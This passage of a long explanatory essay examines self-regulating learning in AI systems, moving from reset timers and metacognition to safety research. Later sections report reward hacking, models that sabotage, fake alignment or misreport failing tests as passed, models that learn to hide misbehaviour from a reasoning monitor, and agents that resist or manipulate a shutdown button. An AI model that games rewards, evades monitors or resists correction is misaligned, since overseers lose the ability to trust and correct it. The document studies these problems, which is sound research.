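Verma recommends watching for falling entropy and a shrinking spread of rewards, which in his experience come 30 to 100 steps before the reward drops. His advice is for reinforcement learning in general and transfers poorly to majority voting, where the reward keeps rising and its spread reaches zero as soon as all the answers agree. Wang also found entropy unreliable by itself. In one healthy run, it fell to 0.04 just before the success rate rose from 28% to 59%.

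*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that the share of majority answers that were correct declined steadily before performance dropped sharply. Measuring this early sign requires the correct answers, so it is an external probe. Shafayat and colleagues recommend another external probe, a small set of labelled problems that shows when to stop training.

### The timer as a test for regulators

Unlike a signal, a timed reset guarantees that no learned error outlasts the interval, even if the signals look healthy, provided the original model is sound. Like any rollback, a reset also discards useful learning. This matters little for an image classifier that relearns in 200 updates, but a lot for a maintenance robot that needs a month to learn about a new pump. For majority-vote training, the equivalent is to stop after a fixed number of updates. However, He and colleagues find that the time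 of collapse depends on the original model, so a limit that suits one model may fail with another.

A regulator that uses internal signals to decide when to reset a model should therefore outperform a timer that resets it on a fixed schedule before researchers credit the signals. For a fair test, researchers could give the timer the same number and kind of resets as the regulator, on the same data. They should tune both on data that they don't use for the final comparison. If the two perform equally well, the benefit comes from resetting and the signals add nothing. For a regulator that throttles learning, researchers should instead compare it with a constant learning rate equal to the regulator's average rate.

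## Is self-regulated learning a form of metacognition?

A regulator measures how learning is going and responds, unlike a timer, which resets a model without measuring anything. A student does something similar when she decides that she knows one chapter but needs another hour on the next. Psychologists call this ability metacognition, and Zhang and colleagues use the same word for their trust-variable agents. The comparison is broadly right, but most regulators cannot determine why learning is going badly, so they may slow it down when an animal or a person would speed it up.

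### Two levels, and a model of one inside the other

The psychologist John Flavell introduced the term "metacognition" in the 1970s. In 1979 he wrote about "cognitive monitoring", which is how people keep track of what they know and how well their thinking is going. Nelson and Narens (1990) described a two-level mechanism for this in *Metamemory*. The object-level does the thinking, such as memorising foreign words. The meta-level receives information about that thinking (monitoring) and changes it (control).

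| Part | A student learning words | A regulator of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Object-level | Memorising | Updates to the parameters |
| Monitoring | Judging how well she knows each word | The sensor and the estimator |
| Control | Studying longer, changing method or stopping | The actuator |
| Model of the object-level | Beliefs about which methods work for which words | Often only a moving average |

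The comparison fails in the last row. Nelson and Narens require the meta-level to contain a dynamic model of the object-level, such as a mental simulation. They cite a 1970 argument by Roger Conant and Ashby, the builder of the homeostat, that steering a changing process towards a goal requires a model of that process. Their student also has a library of study methods, with an estimate of how quickly each one works on each kind of material, so she can try a rhyme if repeating a word fails.

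A moving average of errors shows that errors have grown but not why. It could rise in the same way after a sensor fault, the arrival of a new type of pump or an increase in the learning rate, and each needs a different response.

How much of a model a meta-level needs is debatable. *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* describes a small neural network, evolved in simulation, in which one neuron's state indicates whether the network has anything stored in memory. The paper counts that state as the meta-level's model, though it calls the match with Nelson and Narens approximate. By that standard, a trust variable might also count as a model.

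Other definitions are stricter. Proust (2025), in *Metacognition*, describes a dispute between monists, who think metacognition requires judgements about one's own mind, and dualists, who also include feelings, such as having a name on the tip of one's tongue. Dualists therefore attribute metacognition to monkeys and infants. Monists object that keeping one's balance might then qualify, and dualists reply that metacognition assesses the quality of information and involves conscious feelings. A regulator assesses a process that handles information, but there is no evidence that it feels anything, so it meets neither definition.

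### People also misjudge their own learning

Even if a regulator did qualify as metacognitive, its judgements would not necessarily be reliable. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which college students studied each item until they were sure they would remember it, then recalled only 49% of the items on the test.

One possible reason is that people judge how well they know something while it is still in short-term memory. Preliminary results suggested that their predictions improved if they waited briefly before judging. Or's controller uses a separate probe to guard against a similar mistake.

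Proust also reports evidence that people are more confident in answers they would give consistently, whether or not those answers are right. The language models that learned from their own majority vote had the same weakness.

### The metacognitive loop

The closest precedent for the self-doubting agents is the "metacognitive loop", which Anderson and Perlis (2005) proposed in *Logic, self-awareness and self-improvement* to make machines less brittle. The system notes that something is wrong, assesses the problem and guides a response into place. Simple regulators usually respond without assessing the problem.

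Anderson and colleagues (2006) argue that a machine should monitor its own performance because it can't monitor everything in the world. They give the example of a satellite that turned to observe a star and, in doing so, pointed its antenna away from Earth. Its controllers had forgotten to include a command to turn back, and the satellite could no longer receive one. If engineers had programmed it to expect regular contact, the silence could have triggered a search for the problem.

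The team tested the loop on an agent that used Q-learning, a method that stores an estimated value for every action in every situation. The agent moved around an 8-by-8 grid with rewards in two opposite corners. After 10,000 moves, the researchers changed the rewards, for example from 10 and −10 to −10 and 10. They tried 22 such changes and ran each 20 times. They scored the agent by its average reward as a share of the best achievable average.

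After three unexpected rewards in a row, a simple version of the loop erased everything the agent had learned. A sensitive version also counted an anomaly when a reward took three times as long as expected to reach or when the average reward fell to 85% of its expected level.

The sophisticated version scored each anomaly before responding. A penalty that had turned into a reward got 4 points, for instance, and a minor change in a reward got 1. If three anomalies totaled more than 7 points, the agent started again. Otherwise it kept what it had learned and made more random moves for a while. It then waited 2,000 moves before responding to anything else.

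| Version | Average score after the change |
|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | 0.530 |
| Simple loop | 0.545 |
| Sensitive loop | 0.546 |
| Sophisticated loop | 0.567 |

The best version improved on standard Q-learning by 7%. The benefit was greatest after large changes, and the simple loop did worse than no loop after small ones. For example, when rewards of 19 and 21 swapped places, the best direction from every square stayed the same, but the agent still discarded its policy. Assessing the anomalies seems to have prevented some of this waste. The waiting period may also have helped, but the experiment did not separate the two effects.

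The task was favourable to the loop because the rewards contained no randomness, so any unexpected reward meant that something had changed. Anderson and colleagues see no reason in principle why the loop would fail with random rewards, but they did not test it. They do give a condition for when it improves performance:

(correct alarms × average benefit) > (false alarms × average cost)

The detector in the earlier example of rare destabilising updates raises 9,999 false alarms for every 99 correct ones. It would satisfy this condition only if the benefit of a correct alarm were more than 101 times the loss from a false one.

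The loop can also fail to detect improvements in the environment. If the reward in a corner changes from −10 to 10, an agent that has learned to avoid that corner will rarely go there and find out. Its rewards elsewhere may still be as expected, so its performance gives no sign of the missed opportunity.

None of these agents slowed its learning after a surprise. They discarded old knowledge or explored more, which made their behaviour change faster.

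### How animals and people adjust their learning rates

Psychologists who study animals have also proposed that surprise speeds up learning. In the model that John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall published in 1980, an animal learns faster about a cue whose consequences have recently surprised it. *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* gives a modern version:

A(new) = η · |δ| + (1 − η) · A(old)

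estimate(new) = estimate(old) + κ · A · δ

Here δ is the prediction error, and η and κ are constants. A, the associability, is a running average of the size of past errors, and it scales the next update. If A is 1 and η is 0.5, an error of 9 raises A to 5, so the next error changes the estimate five times as much as it would have before. The self-doubt agent uses a similar signal, the variance of its errors, but its learning rate falls when the variance rises.

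A rival theory is closer to the idea of trust. As *Models of Dynamic Belief Updating in Psychosis* explains, Nicholas Mackintosh proposed that animals learn more about cues that have proved reliable. Researchers have since combined the two theories.

Human learning rates also depend on volatility, or how often the world changes. In 2007 Timothy Behrens and colleagues reported that people learned faster when the chances of reward changed often than when they were stable. People may also average their surprise over time, which should make them less likely to mistake a few random outcomes for a real change. *Neural correlates of weighted reward prediction error during reinforcement learning*, a paper on depression treatment, compared five models of how people adjust their learning rates. A version of the Pearce–Hall model that includes this averaging fit best.

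Brains may make these adjustments with neuromodulators, chemicals that alter the activity of many neurons at once. Kenji Doya proposed in 2002 that dopamine signals the temporal-difference error, acetylcholine sets the learning rate, noradrenaline controls the randomness of choices, and serotonin determines how much later rewards count. This was a theory, and each chemical probably has more than one function.

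### Has the world changed, or is the signal noisy?

A learner should respond to surprise by learning faster only if the world has changed, and should learn more slowly if its observations have become noisier. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility* describes a learner that estimates both how much the world is changing (volatility) and how noisy its observations are (stochasticity). Its learning rate rises with volatility and falls with stochasticity.

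Suppose the maintenance robot estimates a pump's vibration level. Each hour it moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards the new reading. The true level changes each hour by a random amount with variance v, and the sensor adds noise with variance s. At α = 0.5, the variance of the prediction errors is:

(4/3) · (v + s)

At first v is 1 and s is 2, so the variance is 4, and 0.5 happens to be the best learning rate. Then the variance rises to 16. The pump may have become erratic (v = 10, s = 2), or the sensor's wire may have come loose (v = 1, s = 11). The table gives the mean squared error of the robot's estimate at three learning rates:

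| Cause | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump changes faster | 13.1 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| The sensor is noisier | 2.9 | 4.0 | 8.2 |

Halving the learning rate reduces the error by more than a quarter if the wire is loose, but more than triples it if the pump is erratic, in which case the robot should be learning faster. The measured variance is 16 in both cases, so a regulator that measures only the variance can't select the right response.

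The order of the errors can help distinguish a changing pump from a noisy sensor. When the pump changes quickly, the estimate lags behind, and successive errors tend to have the same sign (at α = 0.5, their correlation is 0.38). When the sensor is noisy, the robot overreacts to one reading and corrects itself at the next, so the signs tend to alternate (a correlation of −0.19). A regulator could use this correlation to decide whether to raise or lower the learning rate. The test fails if the sensor's error itself drifts from hour to hour, because the readings look just like those from a changing pump.

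A third possible cause of more variable errors is a learning rate that is already too high, as in the toy model that diverged at α = 1.1. In that case, lowering the rate is the right response even if the world is changing.

*Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* simulates learners that can recognise only one of the two outside causes. A "volatility-blind" learner attributes every surprise to noise, so it lowers its learning rate when the world changes faster. A regulator that lowers the learning rate whenever errors become more variable makes the same mistake.

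People also have trouble telling volatility from noise. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, participants used higher learning rates when volatility was high, as they should. Noise had no significant effect overall, but when volatility was low, more noise raised their learning rates, although it should have lowered them.

### An agent that learns faster under "stress"

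Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, proposes a regulator for PPO that speeds learning up after bad surprises. It has three signals named after emotions. "Curiosity" adjusts how random the agent's actions are, and "confidence" narrows PPO's limit on policy change. "Stress" is a moving average, σ, of the size of negative temporal-difference errors, with positive errors counted as zero. It raises the learning rate:

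α = α₀ · (1 + 5 · tanh(σ))

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as σ grows, so the learning rate can reach at most six times its base value.

In the main test, agents learned to balance a pole on a cart. After 500 episodes, gravity tripled and the pole's mass doubled. The agent with the stress signal recovered in about 45 episodes, and plain PPO never did. However, plain PPO's learning rate had by then decayed to 0.00001, while stress raised the other agent's to 0.0018, 180 times as high. Plain PPO might also have recovered with a constant learning rate, but Tiwari does not report that comparison.

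Tiwari also reports that stress settled at about 4 after the agent had recovered. At that level the formula keeps the learning rate at almost six times its base value, so in this test the signal raised the learning rate but did not return it to normal after recovery.

Noise alone can turn the switch on, even when there is nothing new to learn. If the errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, stress averages about 2 and the learning rate rises nearly sixfold. Tiwari accepts that the agent could mistake noise for a change. The evidence comes from three small simulated tasks with five runs each, reported in a single-author preprint. It does not show that emotions are a better guide to designing a regulator than the distinction between volatility and noise.

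### Language models that interrupt themselves

Recent experiments suggest that some language models have a limited ability to detect or resist changes to their own internal activity. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey as evidence that models can sometimes detect when researchers have altered their activations, the numbers passed between a network's layers. The paper's own experiments test whether a model can get back on topic while such an alteration continues.

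They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large number of features, or latents, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain something, such as how to calculate a probability, and boosted an unrelated latent, such as one for body positions, at every token. In 7.4% of its answers, the model broke off with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and started again. In 3.8% of all answers, the last attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models managed this less than 1% of the time. When no latent was boosted, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart.

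McKenzie and colleagues call this behaviour endogenous steering resistance. To find its source, they looked for latents that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic answers, and found 26. Setting these to zero cut the share of answers with repeated attempts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%. Disabling random latents did not reduce successful self-correction. The 26 latents therefore contribute to the restarts, but most restarts still occurred without them.

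A further test weakens the case for an internal monitor. The team took off-topic text from steered answers and gave it to an unsteered copy of the model as the start of the copy's own answer. The copy restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. About 95% of the copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. Reading the off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, and the model needn't detect anything unusual in its activations.

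The improvement after the restart is harder to explain, because the steering continues. Under steering, the team's relevance score for the model's text averaged 8.7 when the model started from nothing, 30.4 when it continued an on-topic passage, and 54.5 in the text that followed its own corrections. Having on-topic text to continue from therefore explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from an internal mechanism, or the model's own correction might be a better guide than an ordinary passage.

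The researchers also made restarts more common by telling the model to stop if it noticed itself going off topic, which raised the share of answers with repeated attempts to 31.7%. Training a smaller model on examples of self-correction made it restart more often but did not raise the share of restarts that improved the answer, so a model can evidently learn to sound self-critical without getting better at fixing its mistakes.

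In all of this, the model's weights stay fixed while it writes, so a restart repairs one answer but leaves the model just as likely to make the same mistake in the next conversation. To regulate its own learning, a model would have to judge proposed changes to its weights, which McKenzie and colleagues did not test. They warn that a model cannot tell harmful steering from steering its developers use to make it safer, so the ability to repair its answers could also lead it to resist correction.

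## Can learning be stable and still go wrong?

A regulator can keep learning stable while the system becomes dangerous. Concluding that a system is safe because its learning is stable assumes that it is learning what people want it to learn. Internal stability signals can't support that assumption, because they compare a learner's results with its own expectations.

### A robot that learns to cheat

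The temporal-difference error is calculated from the reward a learner receives and two of its own predictions. For any policy and any bounded rewards, some set of value estimates makes the average error zero in every situation. Small errors therefore show that the learner's estimates fit its rewards, but not that the rewards match what its operators want. Similarly, an adaptive controller can hold its output on target with the wrong parameters.

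Suppose the maintenance robot earns 1 for every hour a pump runs smoothly and 0 otherwise, and its repairs keep the pump running smoothly 80% of the time. With γ = 0.9, the correct value estimate is 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. The error is then 0.2 after a smooth hour and −0.8 after a rough one, which gives a variance of 0.16. Better predictions can't reduce this variance, because the breakdowns are random.

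The robot finds that a wad of grease under the vibration sensor absorbs the shaking. From then on it earns a reward of 1 every hour, whatever state the pump is in. The first error after the discovery is 1 + 7.2 − 8 = 0.2, which doesn't look unusual because it is the same as after any smooth hour. If the robot moves its value estimate by a tenth of each error, the estimate climbs from 8 towards 10, the errors shrink by 1% per update, and their variance falls almost to zero.

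As with the stuck sensor, the falling variance makes the self-doubt regulator raise trust, here from 0 to 1 in 50 updates. When the robot is actually repairing pumps, half the readings are above average and trust stays around 0.03. If trust multiplies the learning rate directly, the robot will learn about thirty times as fast from its greased sensor as it did from the repairs.

A more sensitive regulator wouldn't help, because a robot that really kept every pump running smoothly would produce the same numbers, as in the example of the two factories.

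### Optimising an estimate of what people want

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train on a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training optimises too strongly for those predictions. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. Then they optimised a language model's answers for a high proxy score and tracked the gold score, which they did not use in the optimisation.

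The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The team described the gold score, R, as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. In one method, best-of-n, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The other is reinforcement learning with PPO:

R = d · (α − β · d) for best-of-n

R = d · (α − β · log d) for reinforcement learning

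Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy, and α is not a learning rate. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at half the distance at which the whole gain is lost. In the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at 37% of that distance. The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

Far from the starting policy, the proxy score grew roughly in proportion to the distance d, so it didn't show where the gold score peaked. When Gao and colleagues penalised distance from the starting policy, the gold score at any given distance stayed the same, and the penalty worked like stopping early. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a regulator that halves the learning rate will only delay the peak, and training will still pass it unless someone measures the true goal and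 stops in time.

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, and finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. GPT-4 judged the outputs in those tests, so the "true" score was again an estimate.

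How far can optimisation safely go? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the answer to M, the number of comparisons behind the reward model. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

√( min( log M, K ) )

where K is the permitted KL divergence from the original policy. Raising K much above log M risks over-optimisation. In this simple form, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only doubles the safe value of K.

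The experiments support the idea that extra data brings sharply diminishing returns. With the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, but log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain. The experiments also selected or reweighted ready-made answers and didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning. Even so, the result indicates that a regulator would need information about how much human judgement the reward contains, which its gradients and prediction errors don't provide.

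### Emergent misalignment and the loss curve

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a narrow task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Kaplan (2026) recounts in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that the model's answers included the claim that AI should enslave humanity. Emergent misalignment is hard to detect with stability signals because the fine-tuning works as intended, and the model gets better at predicting its training data.

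Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested whether the training loss can reveal emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and saved a checkpoint every ten steps. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. For each model, they built monitors using four training datasets and tested them on three others, which gave 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous.

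The monitor that used training loss missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 16% of the safe ones. A monitor that used the overall size of the parameter change missed 50%, but measuring the change layer by layer reduced that to 17%. The ordinary signals therefore contain some information about misalignment, but far too little for a regulator to rely on.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually grew as the training loss fell, so a falling loss can be a misleading safety signal. They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. No schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model at a similar or lower loss. A regulator that adjusted the learning rate would probably have changed how quickly the model became misaligned,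 but not how misaligned it was once it had learned the data.

A spike in the gradient norm can show that the data have changed, but not whether the change is for the better. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Its gradient norm was lower overall during the safe phase but spiked at both switches. A regulator that slowed learning after each spike would have hindered the correction as well as the return to risky advice.

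Emergent misalignment doesn't affect every model equally. Kaplan cites a test of nine open models in which fine-tuning on insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers only from 0.07% to 0.68%. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice had a stronger effect in other studies, so the training topic also matters.

One kind of stabiliser, a penalty on divergence from the original model, does seem to help. *Objective Matters* (2026) measured whether fine-tuning moved models towards the "Dark Triad" of personality traits: narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a pronounced shift once training reached 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, while fine-tuning with the penalty produced almost none. That makes sense if the original model behaved well, since the penalty keeps the fine-tuned model close to it. If the original had been misaligned, the same penalty would have helped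 preserve that misalignment.

### Measuring a model's traits during training

Some researchers have tried to measure the traits themselves. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, in work for the AI company Anthropic, proposed persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as "evil". To find one, researchers average the activations from responses that show the trait and subtract the average from responses that don't. If h is the model's average activation on a fixed set of questions and d is the trait's direction, scaled to length 1, then the shift during training is:

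shift = h(now) · d − h(start) · d

Nghiem and colleagues tested a persona vector for "evil" on the same 468 checkpoints. It missed only 3.7% of the dangerous ones but flagged 25.5% of the safe ones. Their own monitor, which combined seven traits including honesty, power-seeking and corrigibility, missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones.

However, the monitor gave almost no advance warning. In four of 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before misaligned answers passed 6%. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and later in the other four. The team sensibly recommends using the monitor, which takes little compute, to decide when to run a full behavioural test.

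The monitor also depends on outside measurements. To calibrate it, the team had to judge the behaviour of hundreds of checkpoints, including dangerous ones. When they removed from the calibration almost all the datasets that produced strong misalignment, the miss rate rose to 68%. A monitor calibrated on well-behaved models failed to detect models already misaligned when fine-tuning began. A system that kept learning for months could move outside the range in which its monitor works, and would then need new behavioural tests.

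The directions may stay valid longer than the thresholds set on them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that directions from an early stage of training still steer the same traits in the finished model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests using a related direction to measure how far a model has drifted from its intended character during use. Neither paper shows that a threshold chosen at the start would still be right later.

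Still, behavioural tests can miss changes that an internal measurement picks up. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, reasons in writing before it answers. Its internal trait readings shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, but at 75% its answers still looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice, and they changed only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers shifted steadily too. A developer who tested the model only in its normal mode could therefore have passed it after it had already changed. The experiment covers one reasoning model and deliberately induced drift, so it doesn't show how common this is.

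### Can activations reveal cheating?

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend, as the robot did with the grease. It can affect more than the task where it starts. Kaplan describes a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on its rewards in real coding environments. It then showed misaligned behaviour, including sabotage and pretending to be aligned, in six other tests. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look aligned in conversation, but it stayed misaligned when it worked as an agent. A regulator that used chat tests as its external probe would have accepted that model.

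Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a monitor that estimates at every token whether a model is reward hacking. They trained it on activations from two versions of each model, one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking, and tested it on versions trained on a mixture of the two. Measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers, its F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, depending on the model and the mixture. The signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's, so an alarm based only on the first part of an answer would suit Llama better than Qwen.

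A different signal rises before the cheating starts. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none of which involved cheating. They took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story and called this direction "task badness". Then they gave the model Qwen3.6-27B coding tasks with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by tampering.

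In the ten turns before the model cheated, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the size of its activations. In runs where it didn't cheat, the rise was only 0.2 percentage points. The two groups separated about five turns before the cheating, which gives a monitor some time to respond. But no fixed threshold would work well, because 73% of the runs without cheating also reached the level typical of cheating.

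After the model had tampered with the tests, the task badness signal fell to 0.8%, close to its level on solvable tasks. In honest runs that failed, it stayed at 5.6%. As with the robot's greased sensor, a regulator that treated a low signal as healthy would allow the cheating runs and restrain the honest ones.

The pattern didn't hold in GPT-OSS-20B, where the signal was as high in honest failures as in cheating runs. The experiments also followed models during single tasks, with their weights fixed, so they don't show how the signal would behave during training.

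### When training uses the signal

A developer who has a good signal of misalignment may be tempted to train the model to keep that signal low. As a warning, Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment in which Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever another model caught misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and kept misbehaving.

Activations might be harder to disguise than text, but the evidence so far doesn't settle this. Nghiem and colleagues and Wilhelm and colleagues observed their signals but did not train against them. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues came closer by subtracting the task-badness direction from the model's activations as it worked. Subtracting a moderate amount cut cheating on one task from 97% to 39%, and the model kept trying honest fixes for longer. Subtracting twice as much ended the cheating but left the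 model unable to recognise its own failures, and in 13 of 20 attempts it repeatedly reported that failed tests had passed.

Repeated selection can make a stability signal unreliable, even if the regulator never trains on it. Suppose every run on a certain dataset produces a dangerous model, and the monitor misses 1.8% of dangerous models at random. If the regulator rolls back after each alarm and retries with the data in a new order, it will take about 55 attempts on average to accept a model, which will be just as dangerous as the ones it rejected. Developers can reduce this risk by limiting retries and keeping a separate test that the regulator never uses.

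### Alignment as a feedback-control problem

Others think feedback could keep a system's values on course as it learns. In *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* (February 2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge applies this idea to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system repeatedly builds or becomes a more capable version of itself. Millidge thinks many people wrongly assume that developers must get a system's values exactly right before this process begins. He compares them to engineers who try to reach Mars by aiming a rocket precisely and never correcting its course. Real spacecraft measure and correct their deviations, so a small error at launch does little harm.

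His proposal requires the same parts as any control loop. The sensors would be behavioural tests, attempts by experts to provoke bad behaviour, and tools that interpret a model's activations. The actuators would include further training and direct edits to the model. Developers would also need a set-point, a definition of aligned behaviour precise enough to measure deviations from it. Because delay can destabilise a loop, he suggests pausing the system after each round of improvement until the tests and corrections are complete.

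A simple model shows what these requirements involve. Let x be the system's distance from the behaviour people want. Suppose each round of self-improvement multiplies x by 1.2, and developers then subtract 0.3 times the deviation they measured:

x(new) = 1.2 · x − 0.3 · (measured x)

| Quality of the measurement | What happens to x |
|---|---|
| Accurate and immediate | Shrinks by 10% a round |
| Detects only half the deviation | Grows by 5% a round |
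| Always reads 0.1 too low | Settles at 0.3 |
| Accurate but four rounds old | Swings more and more widely |

Pausing between rounds fixes the delay but not the blind spot or the biased reading. When the reading is biased, the loop is stable but keeps the system in the wrong state.

Millidge's case therefore depends mainly on the assumption that people can measure misalignment. He accepts that developers would need good coverage of the ways a system can go wrong, and that full observability probably requires major advances in interpretability. He also assumes that the system starts out fairly well aligned, that it doesn't resist the pauses, and that each actuator at least pushes in a known direction.

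One reader replied that nobody has a clear set-point or a reliable way to measure how close a model is to it. With such a measurement, the reader argued, developers could simply train the model towards the set-point and wouldn't need control theory. The second claim goes too far, because a test that takes experts a week doesn't provide a gradient for training, and control theory deals with such slow, limited feedback. But the reader is right that feedback control can't compensate for a flawed measurement. Gao's results show what can happen when optimisation relies on one.

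Another reader thought Millidge had misread the pessimists as fearing that small errors would grow with each round. According to this reader, they expect the first system to have the wrong goals already, and to accept correction only until it is capable enough to see that resisting would serve those goals better. Feedback helps with that only if the sensors can detect the wrong goals while the system is still behaving well.

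### The case against closing the loop

*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* draws nearly the opposite lesson from control theory. An open-loop system can't change its behaviour in response to its results, so it improves only when a person changes it, and that person can judge whether the change is wise. A closed-loop system can improve itself without anyone judging the change. The essay therefore proposes a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, especially AI systems that improve themselves or train others. It offers a guess, with no calculation, that this would make people perhaps 20% safer.

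The essay acknowledges several weaknesses in the proposal. No real system is completely open-loop, and someone can combine two open-loop systems into a closed one. A language model with fixed parameters can still change its behaviour by using its memory of earlier results. And human developers will keep improving open-loop systems, which may become dangerous anyway.

The two essays conflict less than they seem to. Millidge wants a loop that measures a system's values, and his version lets people inspect the system during each pause. The moratorium targets loops that leave people out. A regulator that uses only internal stability signals and restarts learning by itself does badly by both standards, because it doesn't measure values or wait for human judgement.

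According to one reply to *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, factories have used neural networks in closed-loop control since the mid-1990s, with limits on the size, speed and direction of each adjustment. Those limits would be useful for learning systems too. But a factory controller usually regulates something like temperature, which engineers can define exactly and check with a second thermometer. Developers don't yet have a comparable independent check on an AI system's values.

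## Who should control the mechanism that slows learning?

Because developers can't measure a system's values reliably, they will sometimes find out after deployment that it has learned the wrong thing, and will need to retrain it. A regulator that can block harmful updates can also block that correction. If engineers discover that the maintenance robot has been greasing its vibration sensors, clean the sensors and resume training, the regulator may cut the learning rate, just as it would after they repaired a stuck sensor. At 3% of the normal rate, a correction that should take a day will take about a month.

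The robot doesn't resist correction in this example. But if it controlled the regulator, it might have a reason to prolong the delay.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it meets at least four conditions:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
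- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or creates other systems.

They argue that most goal-directed agents would resist correction by default. Such an agent judges every option by its present goal, including whether to let someone replace that goal. Suppose the robot could plan this way and its goal was a high sensor reading. It expects a reading of 1 every hour with grease and an average of 0.8 after a correction. It would therefore refuse the correction, even if it knew that the engineers had wanted working pumps.

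The argument applies only to agents that can foresee the effects of their own training and act to change them. Some language models already return to their topic while researchers steer them away from it, but this doesn't show that they are protecting a goal. A more capable agent might behave well during training only to keep its developers from changing its goals.

Soares and colleagues studied a small version of the problem, in which people may press a button that tells the agent to shut down. The designers give the agent a reward for shutting down when someone presses it. Suppose the agent expects to earn 100 if it keeps working, and people press the button half the time. By giving up 2 of its ordinary earnings, the agent can change that chance to 10% or 90%. Its expected totals are:

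| Reward for shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Makes a press less likely | Makes a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 88.2 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 98.2 | 99.8 |
| 200 | 150 | 108.2 | 189.8 |

If the reward for a button press is too low, the agent does best by preventing the press, and if it is too high, by provoking one, perhaps by doing something alarming. The agent leaves the button alone only when the reward roughly matches what it would have earned without the press. The same applies to a button that slows learning.

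Even a perfectly matched reward gives the agent no reason to repair a broken button, so it doesn't meet the third condition. In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements. They also doubted that penalties for tampering would work, because an agent that still gained from avoiding correction would look for methods the penalties didn't cover. *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement*, an article in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, similarly argues that a capable agent can be expected to search for ways around any simple block on self-improvement.

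### Whisky and gold

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike and colleagues tested what happens when an agent can change one of its own settings. The agent moves around a grid, losing 1 point per step, and earns 50 points for reaching a gold coin. It can also earn 5 points by drinking a flask of whisky, but this raises its exploration rate, the share of moves it makes at random, to 0.9.

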